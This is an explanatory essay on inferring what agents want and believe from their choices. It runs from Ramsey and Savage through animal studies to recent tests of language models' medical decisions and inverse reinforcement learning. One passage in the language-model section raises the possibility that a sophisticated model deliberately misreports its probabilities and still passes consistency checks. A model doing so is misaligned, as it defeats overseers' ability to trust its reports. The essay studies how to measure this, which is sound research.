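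The economist John Harsanyi defended the opposite view, that the risks a person will run to get something show how important it is to her. Suppose the second person dislikes the gamble because she would spend the evening at home regretting the dinner she turned down. Then that evening is worse than an ordinary one at home, and the observer should list it as a different outcome. According to this argument, if he describes every outcome fully, no separate attitude to risk remains. Davidson and colleagues took a similar view when they described utility as measuring the "relative decision-determining strength" of different stimuli.

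Harsanyi's critics reply that the expected utility formula is only one way of writing down her preferences. If we square all her utilities, so that dinner scores 0.49 instead of 0.7, and assume that she maximises the average of their square roots, we predict exactly the same choices among gambles. Treating 0.7 rather than 0.49 as the strength of her desire therefore needs some justification beyond those choices.

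The observer could look for that justification in choices without risk. Suppose she is planning ten evenings and is indifferent between ten dinners and some mixture of concerts and evenings at home. If the mixture contains seven concerts, that agrees with the 0.7 from the gambles. If it contains five, that suggests she wants dinner half as much as a concert and dislikes risk. This comparison assumes that the tenth dinner is as welcome as the first, which few people would say of dinners or concerts. But if the two methods agreed across many different kinds of outcome, it would be hard to argue that the gambles mainly measured her attitude to risk.

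Whether 0.7 measures how strongly she wants dinner depends on what "strength" means. If the strength of a desire is just its power to move someone to act, then her willingness to take risks for dinner is part of how strongly she wants it, and 0.7 is a reasonable measure. If strength means how much she would enjoy dinner or miss it, she could score dinner at 0.7 for reasons that have little to do with either.

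### What people will pay

Willingness to pay, the most that someone would give up for an option, is easier to measure than choices among a whole set of gambles, and it applies to almost anything. But it depends on what a dollar is worth to the person paying. Economists often assume that the utility of money rises with the logarithm of wealth. Then someone with wealth *w* who gains *g* in utility from a concert would pay up to *w*(1 − e^(−*g*)). If two people want the concert equally on this scale, with *g* at 0.05 for both, the one with 1,000 dollars would pay up to about 49 dollars and the one with 10,000 would pay up to about 488.

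Wealth can also distort comparisons between one person's preferences. Suppose she would pay 100 dollars for the concert and 70 for dinner. If she has 10,000 dollars, the logarithmic formula makes dinner worth 0.70 of the concert. If she has only 200, it makes dinner worth 0.62, because the last 30 of the 100 dollars would matter more to her than the first 30.

The price also depends on whether she is buying or selling. In 1990 Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave coffee mugs to half the students in a class and let them trade. The typical owner wanted about $5.25 for a mug, while the typical student without one would pay less than $3. The researchers had chosen the owners at random, and a mug adds little to anyone's wealth, so differences in taste or wealth can't explain much of the gap.

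### What animals will work for

One way to compare the strength of an animal's preferences is to see which it gives up when it can't satisfy both. In a study published in 1981, the zoologist Marian Dawkins let hens choose between cages. They preferred litter to a wire floor and a larger cage to a smaller one. When they had to choose between a small cage with litter and a larger one with wire, they chose the litter. The difference in flooring therefore mattered more to them than the difference in space, though this conclusion holds only for the cages she used.

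Dawkins later proposed using demand curves from economics. The experimenter increases the work or time required to get a resource and records how much of it the animal continues to take. If the amount hardly falls, demand is inelastic, as it usually is for food. Experimenters can therefore use food as a benchmark, for example by testing whether a hen will work as hard for access to litter as she does for food.

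Georgia Mason, Jonathan Cooper and Clare Clarebrough used this approach with 16 farmed mink in *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink* (2001). The mink could push through doors to reach seven compartments. One was empty, to show how much the mink valued extra space alone, and the others held things such as a water pool, a second nest, toys and a raised platform. As the researchers added weight to the doors, the mink worked hardest for the pool. The researchers then shut the mink out of some compartments for a day. Losing the pool raised the level of the stress hormone cortisol in their urine about as much as losing food did, while losing the second nest or the empty compartment did not.

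The hormone results are useful because they don't depend on door-pushing, and work is an imperfect measure of preference. A large mink can push a heavy door more easily than a small mink can. When access takes more work, an animal may visit less often but stay longer, so counting visits would underestimate its demand. The type of work can also matter. Hens peck for food anyway, so they might find it easier to peck a key for grain than for litter.

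### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

These methods assume that different ways of asking will at least put the options in the same order. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed that they often don't. They gave people pairs of bets with similar average payoffs, one a likely win of a modest sum and the other a long shot at a larger one. A pair that later researchers also used went like this:

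| | Chance of winning | Prize | Otherwise loses | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 35/36 | $4.00 | $1.00 | $3.86 |
| Long shot | 11/36 | $16.00 | $1.50 | $3.85 |

Participants first chose between the bets in each pair, and later stated the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 people set a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet. Their choices and prices therefore imply opposite rankings of the bets in those pairs.

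The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the effect came from careless experiments, and in 1979 they published a study designed to remove it. Participants who chose the safer bet priced the long shot higher 56 percent of the time when they only imagined playing for money, and 70 percent of the time when they played for real money. Those who chose the long shot priced the safer bet higher only 10 to 13 percent of the time. Carelessness should produce reversals in both directions, so the imbalance suggests that choosing and pricing differ systematically.

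One explanation is that people setting a price start from the prize and don't adjust enough for the odds. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman tested this in 1990 by also asking people to choose between each bet and a fixed sum. Suppose someone chooses the safer bet over the long shot, but prices the long shot at 7 dollars and the safer bet at 4. If she then takes 5 dollars over the long shot, she overpriced it. If she takes the long shot over 5 dollars, and 5 dollars over the safer bet, her choices are circular. Circular choices accounted for only about a tenth of the reversals, and overpricing the long shot accounted for about two-thirds.

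The circles that remain have led some theorists to give up transitivity. *Nonlinear Preferences and Utility Theory* (Fishburn, 1988) develops theories of this kind. Edi Karni and Zvi Safra pointed out in 1987 that preference reversals might instead come from the way experimenters ask for prices. Experimenters usually reward honest prices by drawing a random offer and buying the bet if the offer is at least the price named, so naming a price is itself a gamble. Someone who violates the independence axiom might do best by naming a price that differs from what the bet is worth to her. This can't be the whole explanation, because people reversed their preferences even when nobody was paying them.

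In most of these cases, her choice is probably a better guide than her prices to which bet she prefers, because we know of a specific way the prices go wrong. An observer who has only prices should be cautious about ranking options whose prizes differ greatly in size.

### No common unit

Suppose two friends, Ann and Ben, have to spend an evening together, and an observer wants to find the plan they desire most in total. He measures each friend's utilities from gambles, with 0 for staying at home and 1 for the favourite:

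| | Ann | Ben | Total | Total with Ann's utilities multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concert | 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 10.4 |
| Dinner | 0.7 | 1 | 1.7 | 8 |
| Home | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dinner has the higher total. But Ann's choices fit the numbers 10, 7 and 0 just as well, and with those numbers the concert has the higher total. The theorem fixes each person's utilities only up to the choice of a zero and a unit, and nothing either Ann or Ben does alone connects her unit with his. Davidson and colleagues made the same point about their students' curves. It makes no sense to ask whether one student's curve is steeper than another's at some amount of money, but we can ask whether each student's curve is steeper for losses than for gains, and compare the ratio of those two slopes across students.

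The observer could make everyone's scale run from 0 to 1. This assumes that Ann and Ben care equally about the difference between their best and worst evenings, which may be false if Ben is easily pleased and Ann is not. The totals also depend on which options the observer includes. Suppose Ben would like fishing most of all, and dinner is only as good to him as a 25 percent chance of a fishing trip and a 75 percent chance of an evening at home. If the observer adds fishing to the list, Ben's score for dinner falls to 0.25 and his score for the concert to 0.1. If Ann doesn't care for fishing and her scores stay the same, the concert now beats dinner by 1.1 to 0.95, although neither Ann nor Ben has changed their mind about the concert or dinner.

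What Ann and Ben will each pay for something can be compared in dollars, but if Ben has ten times Ann's wealth, a dollar from him is weaker evidence of strong desire than a dollar from her. An observer can measure how much one mink wants other things relative to food, but the animals' choices don't show that a meal matters as much to a mink as to a hen. To compare the two animals, the observer needs evidence other than their choices, such as stress hormones, and some reason to think that the same rise in a hormone means the same thing in both.

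## Separating what the agent wants from what it believes

An observer who measures utility with gambles must assume that the agent accepts the stated odds. Most choices come without stated odds, so the observer also has to work out how likely the agent thinks each outcome is.

Suppose a doctor uses a blood test that scores patients from 0 to 100 for signs of an infection. Over a year, she treats everyone who scores 60 or more and nobody who scores less. The observer wants to know how bad she thinks it is to miss a case (*m*), compared with treating a healthy person (*f*, for a false alarm). If she thinks a patient is ill with probability *p*, treating has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*f* and not treating has an expected cost of *pm*. So she should treat when *p* is at least

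*f* / (*f* + *m*).

The observer knows that she reaches this threshold at a score of 60, but not what the threshold is:

| Her probability of illness at a score of 60 | How bad a missed case is, if a false alarm counts as 1 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 80% | 1/4 |

All four rows predict the same treatments, so watching her for another year wouldn't help. The observer needs something that changes her beliefs without changing her values. Suppose a study she trusts finds the infection in a third of patients who score 40. She will start treating those patients if she counts a missed case as four or nine times as bad as a false alarm, but not if she counts it as equally bad or less bad. This test works only if she adopts the study's figure as her own.

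### Ramsey's method

The philosopher Frank Ramsey showed in a 1931 paper how to infer both an agent's beliefs and its desires from its choices. *A Finitistic Axiomatization of Subjective Probability and Utility* (Davidson and Suppes, 1956) summarises his strategy in three steps.

The observer first finds a proposition that the agent believes to degree one half and that is what Ramsey called "ethically neutral", meaning that she is indifferent between any two worlds that differ only in whether it is true. The proposition that a coin will land heads is usually ethically neutral. To check that she thinks heads and tails equally likely, the observer can offer her a bet on the coin and see whether she is indifferent to swapping the prizes, as Davidson and colleagues did with their nonsense dice. If the prizes were coffee and tea, he couldn't use the proposition that the heating will fail tonight,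 because she may want coffee more in a cold house. Her indifference to the swap then wouldn't show that she thinks the heating is as likely to fail as not.

Next, he uses the neutral proposition to measure her utilities, again as Davidson and colleagues did. Finally, he uses those utilities to measure her belief in anything else. Suppose she is indifferent between a bet worth *a* to her if the patient is ill and *b* if not, and another worth *c* if the patient is ill and *d* if not. If *s* is her probability of illness, then *sa* + (1 − *s*)*b* = *sc* + (1 − *s*)*d*, which gives

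*s* = (*d* − *b*) / ((*d* − *b*) + (*a* − *c*)).

Suppose a patient scores 60, and the doctor is indifferent between a bet worth 9 if the patient has the disease and 1 if not, and a bet worth 1 if the patient has the disease and 3 if not. Then her probability that the patient has the disease is *s* = 2 / (2 + 8) = 20 percent, and she must count a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm.

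Ramsey required the answer to be the same whatever the stakes. If bets with bigger prizes gave 35 percent, the observer couldn't assign her a single degree of belief. Davidson and Suppes make this requirement an axiom. Ramsey's theory also requires infinitely many choices, a practical obstacle, while theirs requires only finitely many. To do this, they assume that the outcomes are equally spaced in utility. With at least five outcomes, the agent's choices determine her utilities once a zero and a unit are chosen, and determine her probabilities completely. But her probabilities need not be additive. She could satisfy every axiom while giving flu 20 percent, a cold 20 percent, and one or the other 50 percent, even if she thought that nobody could have both.

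### Savage's theorem

The statistician Leonard Savage gave the best-known version of joint recovery in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He distinguished states of the world, which the agent can't control, from consequences, which she cares about. An act assigns a consequence to each state. In his example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and doesn't know whether the sixth is good:

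| | The egg is good | The egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelette, saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette, saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, good egg wasted | Five-egg omelette |

Savage assumed that the agent ranks all possible acts and that her ranking satisfies seven postulates. Four of them do most of the work:

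- Her ranking is complete and transitive.
- If two acts have the same consequences in some states, those states don't affect which act she prefers.
- She ranks the consequences in the same order in every state.
- If she would rather stake one prize on rain than on a win for her team, she would rather stake any other prize on rain too.

The remaining postulates require that she isn't indifferent between all options, that the states can be divided as finely as necessary, and that she prefers one act to another if its consequences are all better. Savage proved that an agent who satisfies all seven postulates chooses as if maximising expected utility. The probability function over the states is unique, and the utility function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

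The doctor's bets reveal the probabilities she assigns. Suppose that, for the same prize, she would rather bet on the patient being ill than on a coin landing heads three times in a row, but would rather bet on two heads in a row than on the illness. If she thinks the coin is fair, her probability of illness lies between 12.5 and 25 percent. Bets on longer series of tosses would narrow the range.

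The proof uses acts that nobody could perform, such as one that produces a six-egg omelette even if the sixth egg is rotten. In *The Role of Subjective Probability and Utility in Decision-Making*, Suppes (1956) could not imagine any behaviour that would persuade him a cook had chosen this act. He thought that ranking such an act meant directly judging how good its consequence is, which an observer can't infer from what the cook does.

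Savage's postulates also require infinitely many acts, and real agents have few. Suppes describes a bread distributor who must order tonight without knowing whether it will rain tomorrow, when grocers will buy less:

| | 700 loaves | 800 loaves | 900 loaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit if it rains | $21.00 | $19.00 | $17.00 |
| Profit if it stays dry | $21.00 | $24.00 | $26.50 |

If a bread distributor cares only about average profit and orders 800 loaves, he must think the chance of rain is between about 56 and 60 percent. But if he owes somebody 24 dollars, and values each dollar beyond that only 30 percent as much as each of the first 24, the same order fits any chance of rain from 27 to 60 percent. Suppes preferred to say that the theory doesn't apply to the distributor, rather than call him irrational for having too few options.

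### Money that is worth more in the rain

Suppose a woman is equally willing to bet 10 dollars on rain or on dry weather. The obvious conclusion is that she thinks each has an even chance. But she may think rain has only a one-in-four chance and value money three times as much when it rains, perhaps because she then has to take taxis:

| | Chance of rain | Value of a dollar in rain | Value of a dollar in dry weather | Chance × value, rain | Chance × value, dry |
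|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| State-dependent utility | 1/4 | 3 | 1 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

Her bets depend only on how the products in the last two columns compare. An observer can multiply the probability of any state by a positive number, divide the utilities in that state by the same number, rescale the probabilities to add up to one, and still predict every choice equally well. If the second row is right, she may still satisfy all of Savage's postulates, since she prefers more money to less in any weather. The theorem would then assign her even odds, which is not what she believes. Savage's probabilities are unique only if the observer assumes that a consequence is worth the same in every state, which the postulates don't guarantee.

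The economist Robert Aumann raised this problem in a letter to Savage in 1971. He imagined a man whose wife needs an operation that he thinks she has an even chance of surviving. The man can choose to win 100 dollars if she survives or 100 dollars if a coin lands heads. He bets on her survival, because he couldn't enjoy the money without her. An observer would wrongly conclude that he thinks she is more likely to survive than not. Savage replied that he thought the problem was serious but would live with it until somebody had a better theory.

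New evidence about the weather doesn't distinguish the two rows. If dark clouds are twice as likely before rain as before a dry day, seeing them doubles the odds of rain in both rows, so both still predict the same bets. A forecast that replaced her own estimate would distinguish them. If it convinced her that the chance of rain is exactly one half, she would bet on rain if she needs taxis, but wouldn't mind which way she bet if she values money equally in all weathers.

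The observer could also treat money in the rain and money in dry weather as different consequences, but Savage's proof would then need an impossible act that delivers money-in-the-rain on a dry day. Ramsey's method has a similar difficulty. He let outcomes include the state itself, so in principle he could compare rain with 10 dollars and dry weather with 10 dollars by offering bets that yield one or the other on a coin toss. But nobody can make the weather depend on a coin toss, so the observer could only ask the agent how she would rank such a bet.

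### The Bolker–Jeffrey theory

In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey dropped the division into states, acts and consequences. His agent ranks propositions by how welcome it would be to learn that each is true, so she can care about rain itself and needn't consider impossible acts. The desirability of "*A* or *B*", when both can't be true, is the average of their desirabilities weighted by their probabilities:

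*D*(*A* or *B*) = (*P*(*A*)*D*(*A*) + *P*(*B*)*D*(*B*)) / (*P*(*A*) + *P*(*B*)).

The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved that a suitably rich ranking of propositions has a representation of this kind, but also that the ranking usually doesn't fix the probabilities. Set the desirability of a proposition that is certain to be true at 0. For any number *k* that keeps 1 + *kD*(*A*) positive for every *A*, these functions represent the same ranking:

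*P*′(*A*) = *P*(*A*)(1 + *kD*(*A*)) and *D*′(*A*) = *D*(*A*) / (1 + *kD*(*A*)).

For example, with *k* = 1/2:

| | *P* | *D* | *P*′ | *D*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Rain | 1/2 | −1 | 1/4 | −2 |

Either she thinks rain has an even chance and dislikes it as much as she likes dry weather, or she thinks it has a one-in-four chance and dislikes it three times as much as she likes dry weather. Knowing how she ranks every other proposition wouldn't settle which is true, unless desirabilities have no upper or lower limit, in which case *k* must be 0. In 1999 the philosopher James Joyce proposed starting from two rankings of propositions, one by how much the agent prefers them and one by how likely she thinks they are. That restores unique probabilities, but the observer then needs evidence of her beliefs that doesn't come from her preferences.

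### Four diagnosis tasks

The most direct evidence of what an agent believes is its own report of how likely something is. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, use such reports to infer the preferences behind language models' medical decisions. They tested GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4 Scout, all from 2025. The models had to judge whether patients had structural heart disease, diabetes or prediabetes, or a fever, and whether crying infants had colic. The heart and diabetes cases came from real patient data, and the fever and colic cases came from probability models that clinicians had built.

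For each patient, the researchers asked the model how likely the condition was. In a separate conversation, they described the same patient and asked whether the model could make a decision, and what it would decide if it had to. They counted "no" to the first question as deferring. If *p* is the reported probability, the expected costs are:

- (1 − *p*) × the cost of a false alarm, for diagnosing the condition;
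- *p* × the cost of a missed case, for ruling it out;
- a fixed cost, for deferring.

The researchers then fitted the costs that made the model's decisions most likely, assuming logit noise. As in any logit model, they could infer only the ratios of the costs from the decisions. They also asked each model for the relative costs directly, once for the condition in general and once for each patient.

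They scored each set of costs by how often the model's actual decision was the one with the lowest expected cost. The last three rows show scores for costs refitted after the prompt changed:

| | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | GPT-5, high reasoning | Llama-4 Scout | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported costs, general | 24.2% | 58.0% | 54.8% | 41.2% |
| Reported costs, per patient | 28.0% | 57.9% | 60.4% | 32.4% |
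| Fitted costs | 82.2% | 74.6% | 61.3% | 73.1% |
| Refitted, given the true probability | 89.8% | 99.2% | 90.6% | 98.8% |
| Refitted, given the model's own estimate | 86.9% | 100.0% | 85.0% | 94.5% |
| Refitted, told what costs to use | 77.4% | 77.3% | 76.7% | 73.7% |

Fitted costs described the decisions much better than reported costs for every model except Llama, whose reported costs for each patient did almost as well. Every model reported a higher cost for a missed case, relative to a false alarm, than its fitted costs implied. Both versions of GPT-5 also overstated the relative cost of deferring.

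Yamin and colleagues conclude that the models describe their own objectives poorly, but the results support a weaker conclusion. The researchers chose the fitted costs to match the same decisions used in the comparison, so the fitted costs have an advantage over any costs the models report. The prompt also asked what the relative costs "should be" in a system for supporting clinical decisions. A model could answer that sincerely and still decide by other costs, as a doctor might recommend a guideline that she doesn't follow.

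High scores can also be uninformative. On diabetes, the fitted costs matched 98.6 percent of the decisions by GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, while its reported costs matched none. But in some tasks the models deferred almost every time, and a deferral cost near zero will match those decisions whatever the model believes. A model that says it can't decide may also be commenting on thin evidence rather than choosing to defer because it assigns deferral a low cost.

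Low scores are ambiguous too, because the method assumes that a missed case is equally bad for every patient. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, explain why some such assumption is necessary. If utilities could vary with the evidence, an observer could explain any decisions by giving the highest utility to whatever the model did. But with the assumption in place, a model that treated missed heart disease as worse in younger patients would look inconsistent.

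Telling a model which costs to use worked only partly. The fitted ratios usually moved towards the instructed ones, but some stopped short and others overshot. They moved the wrong way in 12.5 percent of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 25 percent with minimal reasoning, and did so most often for DeepSeek-R1.

The researchers also used the fitted costs to predict how much each prompt would reduce the harm from the model's decisions. For instructions about costs, they first assumed that the model would adopt the instructed costs and keep its beliefs. These predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual reductions. Using the costs fitted after the instruction raised the correlation to 0.91, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers had estimated those costs from the same decisions whose effects they were predicting.

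Giving the models true probabilities also seemed to change their costs, which should have stayed the same if the models had only replaced their own probabilities with better ones. Predictions that assumed fixed costs had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual reductions, while predictions that allowed the costs to change had a correlation of 0.75. The models deferred less when given a probability, as if deferring had become more costly. The prompt was intended to change only their beliefs, as a trusted forecast would for the woman betting on rain, but it also changed their apparent preferences, so the test did not cleanly separate the two.

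### Whether models act on the probabilities they report

The weights fitted to the two errors, missing a case and treating a healthy patient, are right only if the model acts on the probability it reports. Suppose a model starts treating patients when it reports a 50 percent chance of illness, but the probability it acts on is 20 percent. The observer will conclude that the model gives both errors equal weight, when it gives a missed case four times as much weight as an unnecessary treatment.

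Yamin and colleagues tested how random errors in the reports would affect the fitted ratio. Shifting the probabilities by about 10 percent on average changed the typical ratio by at most 2.5 percent, and averaging five reports changed it by less than 2 percent. Neither check would detect a model that always reports probabilities that are too high. Showing GPT-5 with high reasoning its own earlier estimate raised its score from 74.6 to 100 percent. If the model was already acting on that estimate, seeing it should have made little difference. However, the prompt didn't say whose estimate it was, so the model may have taken it for an expert's.

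*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* tests the assumption on the same tasks and models without assuming any particular costs. If a model's reported probability contains all the information the model used, also knowing its decision should not help anyone predict the true diagnosis. Yamin and colleagues found that it did help in all 16 combinations of model and task, reducing prediction error by an average of 15 percent for Llama and about 5 or 6 percent for the other models. A second test checks whether, as the reported probability rises, the model shifts towards decisions that are relatively better when the patient is ill. Nine combinations clearly passed, six were consistent with passing, and Llama failed on fever.

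A model could pass both tests and still report the wrong probabilities. If it inflated all its probabilities without changing their order, its reports would carry the same information and its decisions would still shift in the right direction. The doctor who says 50 percent and acts on 20 could therefore pass. The researchers note that a sophisticated agent could deliberately misreport its probabilities and still pass.

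An observer who states the costs himself can detect inflated reports, because he knows the probability at which the agent should act. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) did this with six small models in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, using cases from 20 datasets. In one case, needless support for a student costs 100 and failing to prevent a dropout costs 1,000, so the model should intervene if it thinks the chance of dropping out is at least 9.1 percent. When the models answered without reasoning first, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same answer. Introducing payoffs also moved their probabilities by 16 to 24 percentage points, beyond random variation, which violates Ramsey's requirement that belief not depend on the stakes. Reasoning first cut the contradictions to between 5 and 8 percent for three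 of the models.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in each of three areas: kidney disease, the party game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. They tested whether a single hidden number for each case, which they interpret as a degree of belief, could predict the answers. More capable models did better on this test. In the best models, one reported probability had over 90 percent of the predictive power of a belief inferred from all the other answers.

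Some of the questions described the same decision in three ways: as a probability threshold, as a pair of error costs and as a bet. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when the decision was a bet. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose thresholds Smolin and Wilder plot, came closest to switching at the instructed probability under all three descriptions. If it had reported a probability of 50 percent but acted as if it were 20 percent, it would have switched at the wrong point. This is good evidence that the probabilities it reports match the ones it acts on when it is told the costs. It's weaker evidence for decisions like those in the diagnosis study, where the model wasn't told the costs and may not have weighed probabilities against them.

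A model may act on a different probability from the one it reports in a separate conversation, even if both answers are sincere. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, about half the variation in the probabilities the models reported for that case came from differences in the reasoning they had just produced. Asking for the decision and the probability in one conversation would avoid this mismatch, but stating a probability first could change the decision.

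## Inferring goals from sequences of actions

Many actions matter to an agent only because of where they lead. A robot that rolls halfway down a corridor may have no interest in the halfway point. To infer its goal, an observer has to interpret its moves together, separating what each move is worth in itself from what it makes possible later. We assume here that the robot knows where its moves lead and plans well, so that false beliefs and mistakes don't complicate the inference.

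### States, actions and rewards

Computer scientists usually describe such a problem with four things:

- States, such as the robot's possible positions, and the actions open to it in each one.
- Transition probabilities, which give the chance that an action in one state leads to each other state.
- A reward function, which assigns a number to each step. The number may depend on the state, the action and the state it leads to.
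- A discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count. A reward that comes *t* steps from now counts γᵗ times its size.

A policy gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. The best policy maximises the expected value of *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …, where *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*.

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a good policy. In 1998 the computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the reverse problem, called inverse reinforcement learning, of inferring the reward function from the agent's behaviour. He and Andrew Ng published algorithms for it in 2000. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) trace the question back to the engineer Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether one could work out a controller's cost function by watching it act optimally.

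Some reward functions fit any behaviour. If every step earns the same reward, every policy is optimal. A reward of 1 for whatever the agent did and 0 for everything else also fits, much like the utility function that gives 1 to each option an agent took. To avoid such answers, Ng and Russell's method picks, among the reward functions that fit, the one that most clearly favours the observed policy over the alternatives. This is a reasonable way to choose, but the agent's own reward function may not be the one it picks.

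### Two rewards for one corridor

Suppose a robot is in a corridor with two places, A and B, and a goal at the far end. At A, it can stay or step forward to B. At B, it can stay, step back to A or step forward to the goal, where the run ends. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing for any other step, and its discount factor is 0.9. Going straight to the goal is worth 1 from B and 0.9 from A, and every other plan is worth less.

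Now give each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, and change the reward for every step from *s* to *s*′ to

*R*′ = *R* + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell introduced this change, potential shaping, in 1999. Trainers use it to help programs learn when rewards are rare. The robot collects a bonus when it enters a state and pays it back when it leaves. If B has a potential of 5, and A and the goal have 0, the rewards become:

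| Step | True reward | Altered reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at A | 0 | 0 |
| A to B | 0 | 4.5 |
| Stay at B | 0 | −0.5 |
| B back to A | 0 | −5 |
| B to the goal | 1 | −4 |

The best policy under the altered reward is still to walk to the goal, even though that reward seems to describe a robot that loves arriving at B and hates reaching the goal. Each bonus, once discounted, exactly cancels the deduction on the next step, so a plan's total changes only by minus the potential of its starting state. Every plan that starts at B loses 5 and every plan that starts at A loses nothing, which leaves the order of the plans from each starting state unchanged. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, require the potential to be 0 wherever a run ends, because otherwise no later step would cancel the robot's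 last bonus.

An observer could watch a million runs at a discount factor of 0.9 without learning which reward is the true one. If he only wants to predict more runs of the same kind, he can use either. But suppose the discount factor falls to 0.5 and the rewards stay as they are in the table:

| Plan from B | True reward, γ = 0.9 | Altered reward, γ = 0.9 | True reward, γ = 0.5 | Altered reward, γ = 0.5 |
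|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the goal | 1 | −4 | 1 | −4 |
| Stay at B for ever | 0 | −5 | 0 | −1 |
| Step back to A and stay there | 0 | −5 | 0 | −5 |

At a discount factor of 0.5, the robot still goes to the goal with the true reward but stays at B with the altered one. The bonuses and penalties no longer cancel, because that would require a penalty of 2.5 for staying at B, and the altered reward's penalty is only 0.5. A smaller drop in the discount factor would also change the robot's behaviour, since the altered reward makes it stay at B at any discount factor below 0.875.

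Economists have a similar reason for wanting to know people's preferences as well as their habits. Cao and colleagues cite Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people change their decision rules when government policy changes, so their old rules are a poor guide to what they will do under the new policy.

### What a noisy agent reveals

A robot that always takes the best action doesn't show how much worse the others are. Cao and colleagues therefore study entropy-regularised agents, which maximise their rewards plus λ times the entropy of their choices, a measure of how evenly they spread their probabilities over the actions. Such an agent takes every action sometimes. It follows the logit choice rule, applied to long-run totals:

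π(*a* | *s*) = exp((*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)) / λ).

Here *V*(*s*) is the total the agent can expect from state *s*, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total if it starts with action *a*. That total consists of the immediate reward *f*(*s*, *a*) and the discounted value of wherever the action leads, so the formula can be rearranged:

*f*(*s*, *a*) = λ log π(*a* | *s*) + *V*(*s*) − γ × (the average of *V* over the states *a* may lead to).

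The observer can learn π by watching for long enough. Suppose he also knows γ, λ and the transition probabilities. He still doesn't know *V*, and Cao and colleagues prove that whatever values he chooses for it, some reward function produces exactly the observed policy. With *n* states and *k* actions, the reward function contains *nk* numbers. The policy contains only *n*(*k* − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to one. This leaves one free number for each state.

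In *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022) show that these free numbers are again potentials. A change to the expected rewards leaves an entropy-regularised agent's policy unchanged if and only if it is a form of shaping.

Cao and colleagues illustrated the problem with a simulated agent that had 10 states, five actions and a discount factor of 0.95. They gave a program the agent's complete policy, and it found a reward function that reproduced the policy almost perfectly but was wrong. More data wouldn't have helped, since the program already had the whole policy. A program that returns a single reward function has to choose *V* by some convention. According to Cao and colleagues, many popular methods in effect treat *V* as equal in every state, which amounts to assuming that the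 agent never looks ahead.

### Adding a second discount factor

The observer can learn about *V* by watching agents with the same reward function and different discount factors. The reasoning is easiest to follow if one of them is completely impatient, with a discount factor of 0:

1. The impatient agent responds only to immediate rewards. If it takes one action *q* times as often as another in the same state, their rewards differ by λ log *q*.
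2. A patient agent's rates for the same two actions also depend on the values of the states they lead to. Subtracting the difference in immediate rewards leaves the difference between those values, multiplied by γ.
3. The observer links these differences together. The robot's choice between staying and stepping forward compares A with B when it is at A, and B with the goal when it is at B. He then knows *V* everywhere up to a constant, and the formula gives him the reward function up to a constant.

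If λ is 1, an impatient robot with the true reward stays at A as often as it steps forward. With the altered reward, it steps forward about 90 times as often as it stays.

Two discount factors are not always enough. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two discount factors fix the reward function up to a constant exactly when the comparisons between actions connect all the states. This condition can be checked by subtracting each of the other actions' transition probability matrices from the first action's and stacking the results. The rank of the stack, which is the number of independent comparisons, must be one less than the number of states. The corridor meets this condition. Cao and colleagues show that changing the discount factor always works in one family of problems, where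 an agent controls a single quantity and its rewards are quadratic. In their simulation, adding the agent's policy at a discount factor of 0.25 recovered the reward function up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors.

The leftover constant has no effect if the agent receives it at every step forever, whatever it does, but it may matter a great deal if a run can end. Suppose the robot gets an extra 1 for every step until it reaches the goal. At a discount factor of 0.9, staying at B forever is then worth 10 and going to the goal is worth 2, so the robot stays.

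The observer also has to know λ, because a logit model measures gaps only relative to the noise. The behaviour of agents that never err doesn't determine the unit either. Cao and colleagues cite Kareem Amin and others, who showed that watching such an agent in enough well-chosen environments determines its rewards, except for the choice of zero and unit, if those rewards depend only on the state.

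### Changing where the actions lead

The observer can also keep the discount factor fixed and change the environment. Cao and colleagues require the two environments to be different enough that any change to the reward function, other than adding a constant, would change behaviour in at least one of them. Rolland and colleagues turn this requirement into another condition on the rank of a matrix, which a computer can check.

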